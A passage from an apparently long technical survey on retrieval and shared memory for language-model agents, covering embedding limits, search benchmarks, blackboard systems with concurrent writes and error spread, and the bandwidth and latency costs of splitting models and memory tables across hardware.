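With γ = 0.1, searching a million documents requires at least 12 dimensions to retrieve any pair and 3,296 to retrieve any set of 1,000. Retrieving any ten of the 15 million passages in the example would take at least 63 dimensions, far fewer than real embedding models use, so the proof matters more for searches that must return long lists. The proof also depends on the gap in scores. Without a gap, about 2*k* dimensions would be enough for any number of documents, but the vectors would generally need infinite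 precision.

In practice, vectors need more dimensions than this minimum. Weller and colleagues optimised vectors directly so that every pair of documents could be retrieved, without requiring the vectors to represent any text. For 100 documents, the formula gives a minimum of 4 dimensions, but the optimisation needed more than 18.

They also built a test called LIMIT to see how well real embedding models perform. Each of its 50,000 short documents lists things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Every answer is a pair from the same 46 documents, and the queries cover almost every possible pair. The table shows the share of correct documents each method found when searching the full collection and when searching only those 46.

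| Method | Top 2 of 50,000 | Top 100 of 50,000 | Top 2 of 46 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One vector per document (Promptriever, the best of six models) | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| One vector per token (GTE-ModernColBERT) | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% |

Optimised vectors with only 12 numbers are enough to retrieve any pair of 46 documents, and Promptriever's vectors have 4,096. Promptriever's failures on the small version must therefore come from how it represents text, not from the mathematical limit. Training another embedding model on similar queries hardly helped.

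### Keywords, more vectors and a second look

Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the query. In effect, it uses a very long vector with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, which is why it does so well on LIMIT. But it fails when the wording differs. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the score of one embedding model, Qwen3, fell by 39%.

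Another option is to store a vector for each token of a passage. The search program compares every query token *h*ᵢ with every passage token *v*ⱼ, keeps the best match for each query token and adds up the results:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (*h*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)

A passage can then match different parts of a query in different places, at the cost of storing many more vectors.

Re-ranking applies the more careful comparison only to a short list of candidates. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool that cuts documents into overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens and uses single vectors to find the 300 most promising. It then re-ranks these token by token, keeps ten and gives the agent only the most relevant snippet from each. A re-ranker can be very accurate, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro was given all 46 LIMIT documents at once and answered all 1,000 queries correctly. But a re-ranker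 can't recover a passage that the first search missed.

An agent can also get round the limit by searching twice, once for the document at 12 and once for the one at 6, but it has to work out that it needs both.

### Knowing what to ask

The baker's answer depends on two documents that share no words. The manual says that chlorine slows yeast, and the notice says that engineers doubled the disinfectant. An agent has no obvious reason to ask about water unless it knows that bakers use tap water and that water companies often disinfect it with chlorine. With that knowledge, it might ask straight away whether the supply had changed.

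The first search can provide a clue for the next one. After reading the manual, the agent might search for "chlorine in tap water". If this query has the vector (0.28, 0.96), the notice scores 0.96, the recipe 0.80 and the manual 0.54, so the notice now comes first. Repeated search can therefore replace some background knowledge, but the agent still has to connect dough with tap water and infer that the disinfectant is probably chlorine.

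Vuong and colleagues built a tool that combines the agent's query with any reasoning the agent has just written, then turns the combined text into a vector. This can make a vague query more precise, but it can't supply a connection that the agent hasn't begun to make.

### Tests of repeated search

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) created *BrowseComp-Plus*, a test that shows how much of an agent's success comes from its model and how much from its search tool. They began with very hard questions, which might describe a person by five characteristics without naming them. A model looked for web pages that supported each clue, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking them. The final test has 830 questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, many of them chosen because they look relevant but don't contain the answer.

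In 2025, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with keyword search and 70.1% with a Qwen3 embedding model, and it needed slightly fewer searches with Qwen3. On LIMIT, by contrast, keyword search did far better than Qwen3. LIMIT isolates one weakness of vector search, so its scores are a poor guide to which method will work best on ordinary text. The choice of language model mattered even more than the search method. GPT-4.1 scored 35.4% with Qwen3, well below GPT-5 with keyword search.

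Scores have risen a lot since then. With the tool from Vuong and colleagues, GPT-5.4 reached 94.9%. Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B-A3B, which was trained for research and uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token, reached 80.1%. Without tools, the Tongyi model answered 4.6% correctly. Plain vector search raised this to 62.6%, and re-ranking with short snippets raised it to 70.8%. The rest of the gain came from letting the agent read more text around a snippet and replacing repeated snippets with brief references.

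The Tongyi model made about 20 search calls per question, each returning about 1,700 tokens. The agents in the example work in similar steps, so 20 rounds would add about 50,000 tokens to an agent's context, well within a 128,000-token window.

Larger collections were harder. On 232 questions about 6 million Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% and the Tongyi model 28.5%. GPT-5.4 found 58% of the relevant articles and the Tongyi model 36%, although both used the same search tool. Better queries probably explain part of this difference, but GPT-5.4 also searched more and received about three times as much text.

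Agents can also search without vectors. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents search the files directly with command-line programs such as grep, which lists every line that contains a given word or pattern. An agent can combine such commands, for example to find reports that mention both a town and a year, and then read the lines around each match. The table compares the results on all 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus.

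| Model and search method | Correct answers | Cost per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, vector search | 69.0% | $1.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, command line | 80.0% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, command line | 62.9% | $0.11 |

The command line helped agents use documents more than it helped them find documents. In a sample of 100 questions, GPT-5.4 nano found only 28% of the key documents with the command line, compared with 57% with vector search, but it answered 73% of the questions correctly with the command line and 45% with vector search. Part of this advantage may come from reading further into each document, since the test's standard vector search returns only the first 512 tokens.

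Searching with exact commands works poorly in a large store. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, Claude's accuracy fell by 13.6 percentage points and the number of tool calls more than doubled. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%. An agent could use vector search to narrow a large store to a few hundred documents and then examine those with exact commands.

### Linked pages written for agents

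A store can also contain connections made before an agent needs them. *WFM* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a store modelled on a wiki, with linked pages that agents can read. Many earlier systems reduced documents to short records like those in the database Zhao and colleagues used. This makes the connections explicit but discards most of the text. WFM keeps the full passages, links each one to the people, places or things it mentions, and links those to one another.

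A neural network then passes information along the links so that a passage's vector also reflects related pages. After each search, the agent decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it writes a follow-up query, for up to four rounds.

In the bakery example, a strong model could link the notice to a page about chlorine as soon as the notice arrived. Any small agent that read about yeast and chlorine could then follow the link without background knowledge of how water companies work. The system would need that knowledge only once, when the strong model added the document. But no one can anticipate every connection that a future question might need.

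The paper reports better results than rival systems achieve, but it describes some of its figures as "constructed planning values" that still need to be checked with measured runs. Readers can't tell which entries in the main tables come from real experiments, so the results are not evidence that the design works.

### When retrieved passages do harm

Searching can make an agent's answers worse. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) first tested small models without any passages to find which questions they could already answer. The models then answered the questions again with either passages from an ordinary vector search or results whose first passage was guaranteed to contain the answer.

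| Model | Passages | Correct on questions it had missed | Correct on questions it had known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion parameters | Ordinary search | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| 3 billion parameters | Answer included | 12.8% | 54.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | Ordinary search | 8.0% | 48.8% |
| 7 billion parameters | Answer included | 14.6% | 58.4% |

When given the passages, the 3-billion-parameter model, the same size as those in the example, got about half of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. Telling it to use the passages only if they helped made almost no difference. Most of its wrong answers were unrelated to the passage. When asked which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, for instance, it called the peninsula a body of water.

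These figures probably exaggerate the problem. Pandey compressed the models to save memory and counted only exact answers, so a correct answer in a full sentence was marked wrong. Looser scoring would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's 14.6% to about 21%. Some passages contained the right words only by chance. The models also dated from 2024 and had not been trained specifically to use search results. The Tongyi model, which had such training, gained a great deal from search while using about as much computation per token as the 3-billion-parameter model.

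Re-ranking doesn't remove the danger of misleading passages. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* describes cases in which they led to a wrong answer even though the right passages were also present and ranked first.

 *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) therefore argues that a search tool should take into account how well a particular model copes with distraction.

Large models have trouble with retrieved text too. Li and colleagues examined 176 questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly with the command line but not with vector search. In 59 of them, Claude got the answer wrong even though vector search had found every key document. GPT-5.4 scored 84.7% with a tool that returned about 26,000 tokens per search and 94.9% with the one from Vuong and colleagues, which returned about 3,400. But it searched less often with the first tool, so the extra text may not be the only reason for the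 lower score.

### How far better search can replace a larger model

The same experiments show how much a better search tool helps a small model and a large one. In the table, the weaker tool is the one designed for the Tongyi model, and the stronger one is CORE.

| Collection | Tongyi, weaker tool | Tongyi, better tool | GPT-5.4, weaker tool | GPT-5.4, better tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
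| 100,000 web documents | 65.7% | 80.1% | 84.7% | 94.9% |
| 6 million Wikipedia articles | 17.2% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 51.3% |
| 553 million web documents | 24.6% | 45.6% | 50.9% | 68.4% |

With the better search tool, the Tongyi model came within about five percentage points of GPT-5.4 with the weaker tool. GPT-5.4 also improved with the better tool, and when both models used it, GPT-5.4 led by 15 points on the smallest collection and by 23 on the other two. Better search narrowed the gap between the models on two collections and widened it on Wikipedia. The largest collection had only 57 questions, so a difference of a few points there means little.

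Training can matter as much as size. OpenResearcher-30B-A3B, a research model about the same size as the Tongyi model, scored 62.4% on the smallest collection with the better tool, almost 18 points lower. A small model trained to search well can therefore do much of a larger model's work, at least when the answer is a short fact that documents can confirm. These tests don't show whether it could also use a store to design a machine or develop a theory.

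They also don't show that a model with only 3 billion parameters would do as well. The Tongyi model has ten times as many, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* found that factual recall depends on the total, not on the number used for each token. Some of that extra knowledge may help the model decide what to search for. Because the agents in the example system share their weights, switching to a model of this kind would add only about 55 gigabytes per server and about a tenth more computation per token.

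## Can many agents write to one store without corrupting it?

LIMIT and BrowseComp-Plus use fixed collections, so one agent's mistake can't change what another agent finds. Agents that can write to the store can save each other work, but they can also destroy each other's entries or fill the store with errors. Computer scientists faced the same risks in the 1970s, when they built systems in which many programs worked on one problem by writing to a shared store called a blackboard.

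### How Hearsay-II used a blackboard

Hearsay-II, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, answered spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) reports that the system had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly.

Its blackboard held competing guesses about what the speaker had said, at levels from short segments of sound to syllables, words and phrases. Specialist programs, called knowledge sources, added guesses or changed existing ones. Each had an action and a condition that described what had to be on the blackboard before the action could run. The programs never called one another but responded to changes on the blackboard. For example, one turned sound segments into syllables, and the new syllables triggered another that proposed words.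 Many programs were usually ready to act at once, so a scheduler estimated how useful each waiting action would be and ran the most promising one.

In one example, the speaker asked, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?" Partway through, the blackboard held the phrase "and Feldman" with a rating of 90 out of 100. One knowledge source used the grammar to list 100 words that could come before it. A second compared these words with the recording and rejected 76 of them. Of the rest, "Feigenbaum" got the highest rating, 80, ahead of "Weizenbaum" and three other names at 70. A third added the phrase "Feigenbaum and Feldman" to the blackboard with a rating of 85, and the scheduler gave priority to extending it.

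The start of the sentence was harder. After "are", the system rated the wrong word, "Reddy", at 85 and the right word, "any", at only 65, but it kept both on the blackboard. Later, a program found that "any" also fitted before "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" and joined the two halves to complete the sentence. If the blackboard had kept only the highest-rated word, the system would have had to find "any" again.

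### Language models at the blackboard

Several recent systems replace the specialist programs with language models. *ARIADNE* (2026), for instance, describes a blackboard for agents that write programs for coding competitions. The paper distinguishes a blackboard from simple shared memory because agents gradually build up hypotheses, constraints and partial results on a blackboard.

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) used a blackboard to find data in large collections of files. A main agent posts a request without naming a recipient. Each helper looks after one group of files, or searches the web, and decides for itself whether it can contribute. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system averaged 28.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 24.0% when the main agent assigned tasks to named helpers. It took about as long,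 because the helpers worked in parallel, but cost 1.8 times as much, so some of the improvement may come from the extra computation.

The helpers write their answers on a separate board that only the main agent can read, so that they don't influence one another. The experiment therefore supports letting agents volunteer for work, but it offers little evidence on whether they can safely edit the same material.

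*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes a system in which every agent reads the whole public blackboard and adds a message to it. A critic points out errors, a cleaner deletes useless messages, and a conflict-resolver looks for contradictions and asks the agents responsible to discuss them in private. The system averaged 81.7% across six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, compared with 80.6% for the best competing multi-agent system and 80.1% for a single Qwen model reasoning step by step.

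A control unit chooses which agents act in each round, much like the scheduler in Hearsay-II. When Han and Zhang removed it and let the agents decide for themselves, accuracy hardly changed, but the system used about 3 to 4.5 times as many tokens.

### When two agents change the same entry

Any number of agents can read an entry without affecting one another, but when they write to it, the result depends on the order of the writes. Suppose two agents are investigating why a baker's dough rises slowly. Agent A finds the notice about extra disinfectant in the water, while Agent B finds a record of flour kept in a cold room.

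| Time | Action | Entry afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | Both agents read the entry | Cause unknown |
| 10 seconds | Agent A replaces it with its conclusion | Cause: chlorine in the water |
| 12 seconds | Agent B replaces it with its conclusion | Cause: cold flour |

Agent A's conclusion is gone, and a later reader can't tell that the agents disagreed. Agent B never saw the explanation about chlorine, so it didn't reject it.

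A lock would prevent this by giving Agent A sole access to the entry, so Agent B couldn't read it until A had finished. The store could instead number each version of the entry. If both agents read version 7 and A's change creates version 8, the store rejects B's change because it is based on version 7. Agent B then reads the entry again and can record both possible causes.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simpler blackboard that stores each entry's author and time and resolves conflicts by keeping the entry with the higher confidence. This is quick, but the more confident agent may be wrong. In Hearsay-II, the same rule would have replaced the correct word, "any", with "Reddy".

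Fennell and Lesser (1975), in *Parallelism in AI Problem Solving*, measured the overhead of protecting the shared store in an early version of Hearsay-II. Hearsay-II used locks, but a program could also mark the entries its reasoning depended on and keep working. If another program changed a marked entry, the first program received a warning, which it checked before writing. Marking took more computation than locking but kept fewer programs waiting.

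In one simulation, the same work took 1,076 seconds on one processor, 389 on four, 350 on eight and 351 on 16. About half the running time was spent coordinating the programs, and locks were a major reason why extra processors stopped helping. In a larger version of the simulated system that received all its input at once, 16 processors did as much work as 5.6 fully busy ones. Without locks, and with as many processors as it could use, the system did as much work as 14.7 fully busy ones. But nothing then protected the programs from one another's changes, so a safe system might not reach this speed.

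Language-model agents would hold locks for much longer than these programs did. If each agent in the example system locked an entry for a full ten-second round, the last of 20 agents would wait 190 seconds to start. With version numbers, no agent would wait, but if all 20 kept trying at the same time, they would waste 190 rounds of work in total. Version numbers are therefore better for entries that agents rarely change at the same time, and locks are better for the few that many agents try to change at once.

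Neither method detects a contradiction between two separate entries. If Agent A writes about the water in one entry and Agent B writes about the flour in another, both changes succeed. A conflict-resolver that reads the whole blackboard can find these contradictions while the blackboard is small. But a store of 15 million passages contains about 112 trillion pairs, so an agent would have to use search to choose which ones to compare, and could miss some contradictions.

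### Waiting for the latest version

Large stores usually keep several copies of their contents, so that the data stays available if one copy fails. Under strong consistency, once the store has confirmed a change, every later read returns that version or a newer one, whichever copy it uses. Eventual consistency guarantees only that the copies will become identical some time after the changes stop. Until then, a read may return an old version.

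Suppose there are three copies of the store in different cities, and a round trip between any two takes 80 milliseconds. One way to achieve strong consistency is to write every change to two copies and read from two copies. At least one of the two copies read will have the latest version, but each operation takes 80 milliseconds longer. With eventual consistency, the nearest copy can answer immediately. If a correction takes two seconds to reach the other copies, and they receive one query a second between them for that entry, about two agents will get the old version.

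For the agents in the example, 80 milliseconds is less than 1% of a ten-second round, so the delay from strong consistency would be acceptable. But if the link between cities fails, a strongly consistent store has to refuse some requests. With eventual consistency, agents could keep reading and writing, but a person or a program would have to reconcile the copies later.

Even strong consistency can't update text that an agent has already retrieved, so the agent would have to check an entry again before writing anything based on it. If the latest version of an entry is false, strong consistency only ensures that every agent gets the same false version.

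### How one false entry becomes many

Suppose an agent wrongly records that the baker's town doesn't add chlorine to its water. A second agent reads this, rules out the water and writes that the yeast must be weak. A third finds both entries and recommends a new yeast supplier. Both entries depend on the same mistake, though they look like two separate pieces of evidence.

A simple model shows how fast this could happen. Suppose 1% of the original entries are false, and each new entry relies on three from the previous generation. An agent also makes a mistake of its own 1% of the time. If a new entry is false whenever one of its sources is false or the agent makes a mistake, the share of true entries changes from *s* to

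0.99 × *s*³

The share of false entries rises from 1% to about 4%, then 12%, and then 33%. The model is pessimistic because it assumes that errors are independent and that no agent notices them. Agents that check their conclusions against original documents would do better. Hearsay-II had this kind of protection because it compared each new word with the recording.

Han and Zhang's results may show signs of such spread, though the two didn't trace individual errors. On MMLU, all their agents agreed on an answer to 89.8% of the questions, but the system answered only about 85% correctly. The agents must therefore have agreed on a wrong answer to at least 4% of the questions. They may have picked up these mistakes from the blackboard or made them separately.

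Their system's accuracy also fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points on three tests when the cleaner marked redundant messages instead of deleting them. Differences this small could be due to chance.

The effect of sharing also depended on the model. On competition mathematics, a team of Llama agents scored 58.4%, while a single Llama model reasoning step by step scored 62.2%. With Qwen, the team scored 78.6% and the single model 76.4%. Han and Zhang suggest that Llama is weaker at mathematics. If so, agents may need to be good enough to reject each other's mistakes before a shared workspace helps them. That would be a problem for lightweight agents, because retrieved passages often misled the small models in Pandey's tests.

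### Separate stores for facts and experiences

Old and new claims can also conflict even when no one has made a mistake. Roynard (2026) argues in *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* that developers handle such conflicts badly because they store facts and experiences together and apply the same rules to both.

Roynard proposes keeping facts in a shared knowledge store. When a better claim arrives, the system would keep the old one but mark it as superseded, link the two, and record their sources. Each agent would also have its own memory of events, such as what a user said yesterday, which would fade unless reinforced. This memory would record when an event happened and when the agent learned of it, because the agent may learn of an event some time after it happened. The proposal has two more layers, one for lessons about how to act and one for the reasoning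 itself.

A small pilot compared this separation with a single store, using questions from BEAM, a test of memory over long conversations. According to Roynard, every system had scored below 0.05 on BEAM's questions about contradictions when the material ran to ten million tokens. The pilot used much shorter material, about 100,000 tokens, and 80 questions about contradictions or time, drawn from 20 conversations. A perfect router, which knew the type of each question in advance, sent each one to the knowledge store or the memory store.

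The overall score was 0.463 with separate stores and 0.334 with the single store. Separate stores raised the score by 0.106 on contradictions and by 0.150 on questions about time. The 95% confidence interval for the overall gain was 0.04 to 0.22, so the separate stores probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

No real system would have a perfect router. When Roynard replaced it with one that guessed the type from keywords, the separate stores scored 0.125 lower than the single one. The comparison covered only two conversations, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it suggests that an agent may do worse with two stores if it often searches the wrong one.

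The pilot had other limits, most of which Roynard acknowledges. It didn't test routing separately from the new storage rules. All searches used keywords, and the same model, Gemma 4 26B, wrote and scored the answers. The pilot also didn't have many agents changing a store at once, so it provides evidence about organising conflicting information but not about preventing conflicting writes.

### What the safeguards catch and how long they take

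*Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of communication between agents, warns that blackboards need protection against bottlenecks, misinformation and malicious input. These aims can conflict, because checking entries takes time and can worsen bottlenecks. If each of the 1,000 agents in the example wrote one note of 100 tokens per round, the store would receive 100 notes a second. At that rate, a store of 3 billion tokens would double in about three and a half days.

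Recording where each note came from, as Gao and colleagues also propose, adds almost no delay. The record can reveal that two entries rest on the same source, as in the example of the weak yeast. If someone discovers a false entry, they can also use the record to find everything that agents derived from it. If agents base three new entries on each old one, that means finding 39 entries after three generations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly recommends giving each task that passes between agents an identifying number, so a developer can trace a failure back to where it began. But provenance doesn't show that a claim is true. An agent can cite a document that doesn't support its claim, and another agent has to read the document to find that out.

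Expiry removes old entries or gives them less weight. It doesn't make agents wait, and it works well for information that goes out of date, such as today's stock levels. It is a poor defence against errors, however. Roynard describes a database called NornicDB in which general knowledge has a half-life of 69 days. If a false entry reached one agent a second, agents would receive it about 6 million times before its weight halved. A correct research finding would lose weight just as fast, even though it was still true. Roynard suggests keeping facts indefinitely and favouring recent ones only when a question calls for them.

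Review before writing is the only one of these safeguards that can stop an ordinary mistake before anyone else reads it. In the simple model above, suppose reviewers caught nine out of ten new mistakes, including those in the original entries, but none inherited from sources. After three generations, about 4% of new entries would be false instead of 33%. But if each review took ten seconds, 100 notes a second would keep 1,000 reviewers busy, as many as there are agents writing. Reviewers that used the same model as the writers might also miss the same mistakes. The system would need fewer reviews if it let agents use unreviewed notes in their own work and reviewed a note only when an agent wanted to share it as an established fact.

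Access rights limit which agents can change which entries. Checking permission takes very little time. It can keep out an intruder or confine a faulty agent to one part of the store, but it doesn't catch mistakes by agents that have permission. The strictest version allows only one agent to write, which also prevents agents from overwriting each other. Salemi and colleagues come close to this by letting only the main agent decide what to do with the helpers' answers, and Yan reported that Cognition's teams work best when a single agent makes the changes.

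One writer would be far too slow for the example system. At 50 tokens a second, it could publish one 100-token entry every two seconds, and 200 notes would arrive in that time. The system could divide the store by subject among 200 such writers, but the writer responsible for water and the one responsible for flour could still publish contradictory explanations for the slow dough.

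## How much bandwidth and how little delay do the parts need?

Every division of a system, whether among writers, agents or chips, creates links that take time to use. If the parts can't compute while they wait for each other, then

total time = computing time + *n* × (*L* + *S*/*B*)

Exchanges between the parts add *n*(*L* + *S*/*B*) to the time a job takes, where *n* is the number of exchanges, *L* the latency of each, *S* the message size and *B* the bandwidth. Suppose a job needs ten exchanges of 1 megabyte over a link with a latency of 50 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 100 megabytes a second. Each exchange takes 50 + 10 = 60 milliseconds, so all ten add 0.6 seconds. Doubling the bandwidth would save 0.05 seconds, while halving the number of exchanges would save 0.3 seconds.

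Buying more bandwidth doesn't make signals travel faster. Light covers about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre, so a round trip to a store 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds. Over long distances, where a designer can split a system therefore depends largely on how many exchanges the parts need.

### A cut inside every layer

Each layer of a transformer has two main stages. One brings in information from other tokens, and the other processes each token separately. If several chips each hold part of every layer's weights, each chip computes part of each stage's result, and the chips have to combine these parts before the next stage can begin. A model with 80 layers therefore needs about 160 exchanges for every token it generates.

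If each of the 160 exchanges took 30 milliseconds, the model would spend 4.8 seconds waiting for every token, long enough for an agent in the example system to write 240 tokens. More bandwidth would hardly help, because the messages already take little time to transmit. A hidden state of 8,192 numbers takes up 16 kilobytes, which a link of 10 gigabits a second carries in 13 microseconds (millionths of a second), so all 160 messages would take about 2 milliseconds. If the chips were in one server and each exchange took 5 microseconds, the total wait per token would be 0.8 milliseconds.

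Cutting the same model between two layers works much better. One site could hold the first 40 layers and another the last 40. The hidden state would cross the link once per token, and the chosen token would come back. This round trip would add 30 milliseconds per token, so a model that otherwise wrote 50 tokens a second would slow to 20. The sites could work on other requests while they waited, so their total output might hardly fall, but each user would wait longer.

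Putting the experts of a mixture-of-experts model at different sites would be much harder, because each token goes to new experts in one layer after another, and their results have to come back each time.

### A cut between the agents and their store

An agent in the example system contacts its store once every 500 tokens. With a latency of 30 milliseconds, it would wait an average of 0.06 milliseconds per token, 1/80,000 as long as the model split within every layer. If the network and the search together took 100 milliseconds, they would add 1% to a ten-second round.

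The traffic is small as well. At four bytes per token, a reply of 2,000 tokens is 8 kilobytes, so 100 replies a second come to 0.8 megabytes a second, which a home internet connection could carry.

A slow search would delay an agent more than a distant store would. Some of the tools that Jaiswal and colleagues measured typically took up to ten seconds to reply, and an agent that waited ten seconds in every round would work at half speed.

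Reading the retrieved text is the larger load. The agents read 200,000 retrieved tokens a second, four for each one they write, which takes about 1.2 quadrillion operations a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU, can do about 1 quadrillion a second at 16-bit precision, and less in practice, so the retrieved text alone would need at least two of them. A faster link wouldn't reduce this work, but a search tool that returned 500 well-chosen tokens instead of 2,000 would cut it by three-quarters.

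### A table that the model consults for every token

Engram, DeepSeek's table of stored vectors for short phrases, needs a lookup for every token, but the lookup can overlap with computation. The tokens alone determine which rows are needed, so the software can request the rows as soon as the latest token is available. The rows transfer while the model computes its earlier layers, and computation pauses only if they arrive late.

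Cheng and colleagues measured throughput with a 100-billion-parameter table stored in a server's main memory instead of on the GPU. The table supplied the model's second layer, and every row the model looked up had to cross the link to the GPU. Throughput fell by 1.9% with a 4-billion-parameter model and by 2.8%, from 6,316 to 6,140 tokens a second, with an 8-billion-parameter model. A small share of phrases accounts for most lookups, so keeping their rows on the GPU could reduce the loss.

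In Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL*, the table moves out of the server altogether, into a pool of memory that several servers share. DeepSeek hadn't released a trained Engram model, so the researchers based their calculation on Qwen3-32B, which wrote about 70,000 tokens a second on four H200 GPUs when it handled 256 requests at once. They assumed that two layers would each fetch 5 kilobytes per token:

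70,000 × 5 KB × 2 = 0.7 GB a second

An ordinary data-centre network of 100 gigabits a second can carry 12.5 gigabytes a second, so the average traffic is easy to handle. The delay is much harder. For a table that supplies layer *k*, the time to fetch the rows has to satisfy

*L*(pool) < *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₖ₋₁

where *t*ᵢ is the time layer *i* takes to compute. Qwen3-32B took 3.6 milliseconds to run its 64 layers, or about 56 microseconds for each. A table that supplies layer 2 has only the first layer's computation to hide behind, so its rows must arrive within 56 microseconds. A table that supplies layer 15 has about 780.

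Light travels 11.2 kilometres through fibre in 56 microseconds. The signal has to travel there and back, so the memory must be less than 6 kilometres away, even if the switches and the memory cause no delay. For layer 15, the limit would be about 78 kilometres.

Traffic also comes in short bursts that the average doesn't show. The rows for 256 tokens at one layer total about 1.3 megabytes, and moving them in 56 microseconds requires about 23 gigabytes a second. Ma and colleagues conclude that bandwidth is not the main bottleneck, which is true of the links to their memory pool, since those can carry up to 64 gigabytes a second. But by their own figures, the 100-gigabit network, which carries at most 12.5 gigabytes a second, would be too slow for layer 2, even though it would be idle most of the time.

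Moving the table to a later layer would allow more time for its data to arrive, but it can make the model worse. When Cheng and colleagues tried a single table at each layer of a smaller model in turn, layer 2 gave the best result. Splitting the table between layers 2 and 6 was slightly better and gave the second part more time to arrive.

### What the memory-pool experiment measured

The pool that Ma and colleagues built uses Compute Express Link (CXL), a hardware standard that lets processors read shared memory almost as if it were their own. They compared it with remote direct memory access (RDMA), a common way for one server to read another's memory over a network. Each lookup reads many pieces of data of only 320 bytes each, and RDMA is inefficient for such small messages. In their tests, RDMA took orders of magnitude longer than local memory, while CXL was nearly as fast as local memory.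 The RDMA software caused part of the delay, and the researchers think a version designed for Engram could be much faster.

They then measured how many tokens a second two smaller models could process on one GPU.

| Model | No table | Table in the server's own memory | Table in the shared pool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 6,184 | 5,684 | 5,614 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,186 | 3,910 | 3,895 |

Adding a table reduced throughput by 7% to 8%, but moving the table from the server to the pool reduced it by only another 1.2% for the smaller model and 0.4% for the larger. When a second server used the pool at the same time, throughput fell by at most 1.5%.

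However, these models hadn't been trained with such a table, so the software fetched the rows and did the calculations without adding the results to the hidden states. The experiment therefore measured speed, not the quality of the answers.

It also didn't test the 56-microsecond deadline. At about 5,600 tokens a second with 256 requests at once, each step takes roughly 46 milliseconds. Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, so each layer takes more than a millisecond, about 20 times as long as in the calculation for Qwen3-32B. A faster system would leave the pool much less time. The test also used only two servers with two GPUs each.

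The main attraction of a pool is that it can cost less. Ma and colleagues estimate that giving 16 servers their own copies of a 100-billion-parameter table would require $48,000 of memory, while a shared pool would cost about $17,000. With only two servers, the pool would cost more, at $9,820 rather than $6,000.

Solid-state disks are cheaper still, but slower. In *TF-Engram*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept a table of 100 million phrases on one and used it with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Throughput fell from 481 to 439 tokens a second when phrases were not fetched in advance. They then used an intermediate layer to guess the next token, so the software could fetch likely phrases before the model had finished choosing that token. A wrong guess only wasted a transfer, because the full model still chose the token. This raised throughput to 462 tokens a second, recovering a little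 over half of the loss.

### Messages richer than text

Agents take much longer to write text than to send it. An agent in the example system needs ten seconds to write a 500-token message, which is only 2 kilobytes. Agents that passed hidden states or key-value caches to each other could skip the writing, but they would have to send much more data.

The table compares the options for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model Jaiswal and colleagues ran, assuming two bytes per number. The last column shows the traffic if the example's store sent its 100 replies a second in each form.

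| Form | Size of 2,000 tokens | 100 replies a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 8 KB | 0.8 MB/s |
| Cache from one layer | 4.1 MB | 0.41 GB/s |
| One hidden state per token | 8.2 MB | 0.82 GB/s |
| Cache from all 48 layers | 197 MB | 19.7 GB/s |

If a store sent complete caches instead of text, the agents could skip most of the work of reading, but the store would send about 25,000 times as much data. The cached passages would also need adjusting, because each cache depends on its passage's position and on the text before it. Sending caches can therefore save some computation, but it is practical only if the store is on a very fast network.

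Agents also use caches to communicate with each other. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) had one model help another answer multiple-choice questions. Both models read the question. A small neural network called a fuser then translated the first model's cache and combined it with the second's, and the second model wrote the answer. For comparison, they also had the first model write out an analysis for the second to read instead of sharing its cache.

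Passing caches instead of text raised average accuracy by 3.1 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the first model, and was faster. In a test with two models of about half a billion parameters, the total time fell from 1,596 milliseconds to 445. When passing text, the first model took 1,312 milliseconds to write its 80-token analysis, while combining the caches took 90. Both models ran on the same GPU, so these times don't include network delay.

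Much of the gain in accuracy did not depend on a second model's knowledge. When Fu and colleagues simply trained the receiving model further on the same data, it averaged 41.5% on four tests. Using a fuser to combine the receiving model's cache with one from a copy of the same model raised the average to 46.4%, and using a different model raised it only to 48.0%. The tests also limited answers to 64 tokens, which left the models little room to reason in text.

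The fuser is a serious obstacle to using this method with many different models. In one experiment it had 478 million parameters, nearly as many as the receiving model. Each sender-receiver pair needs its own fuser, so ten models that all exchange caches would need 90. Fu and colleagues list the overhead of connecting many models as an open problem.

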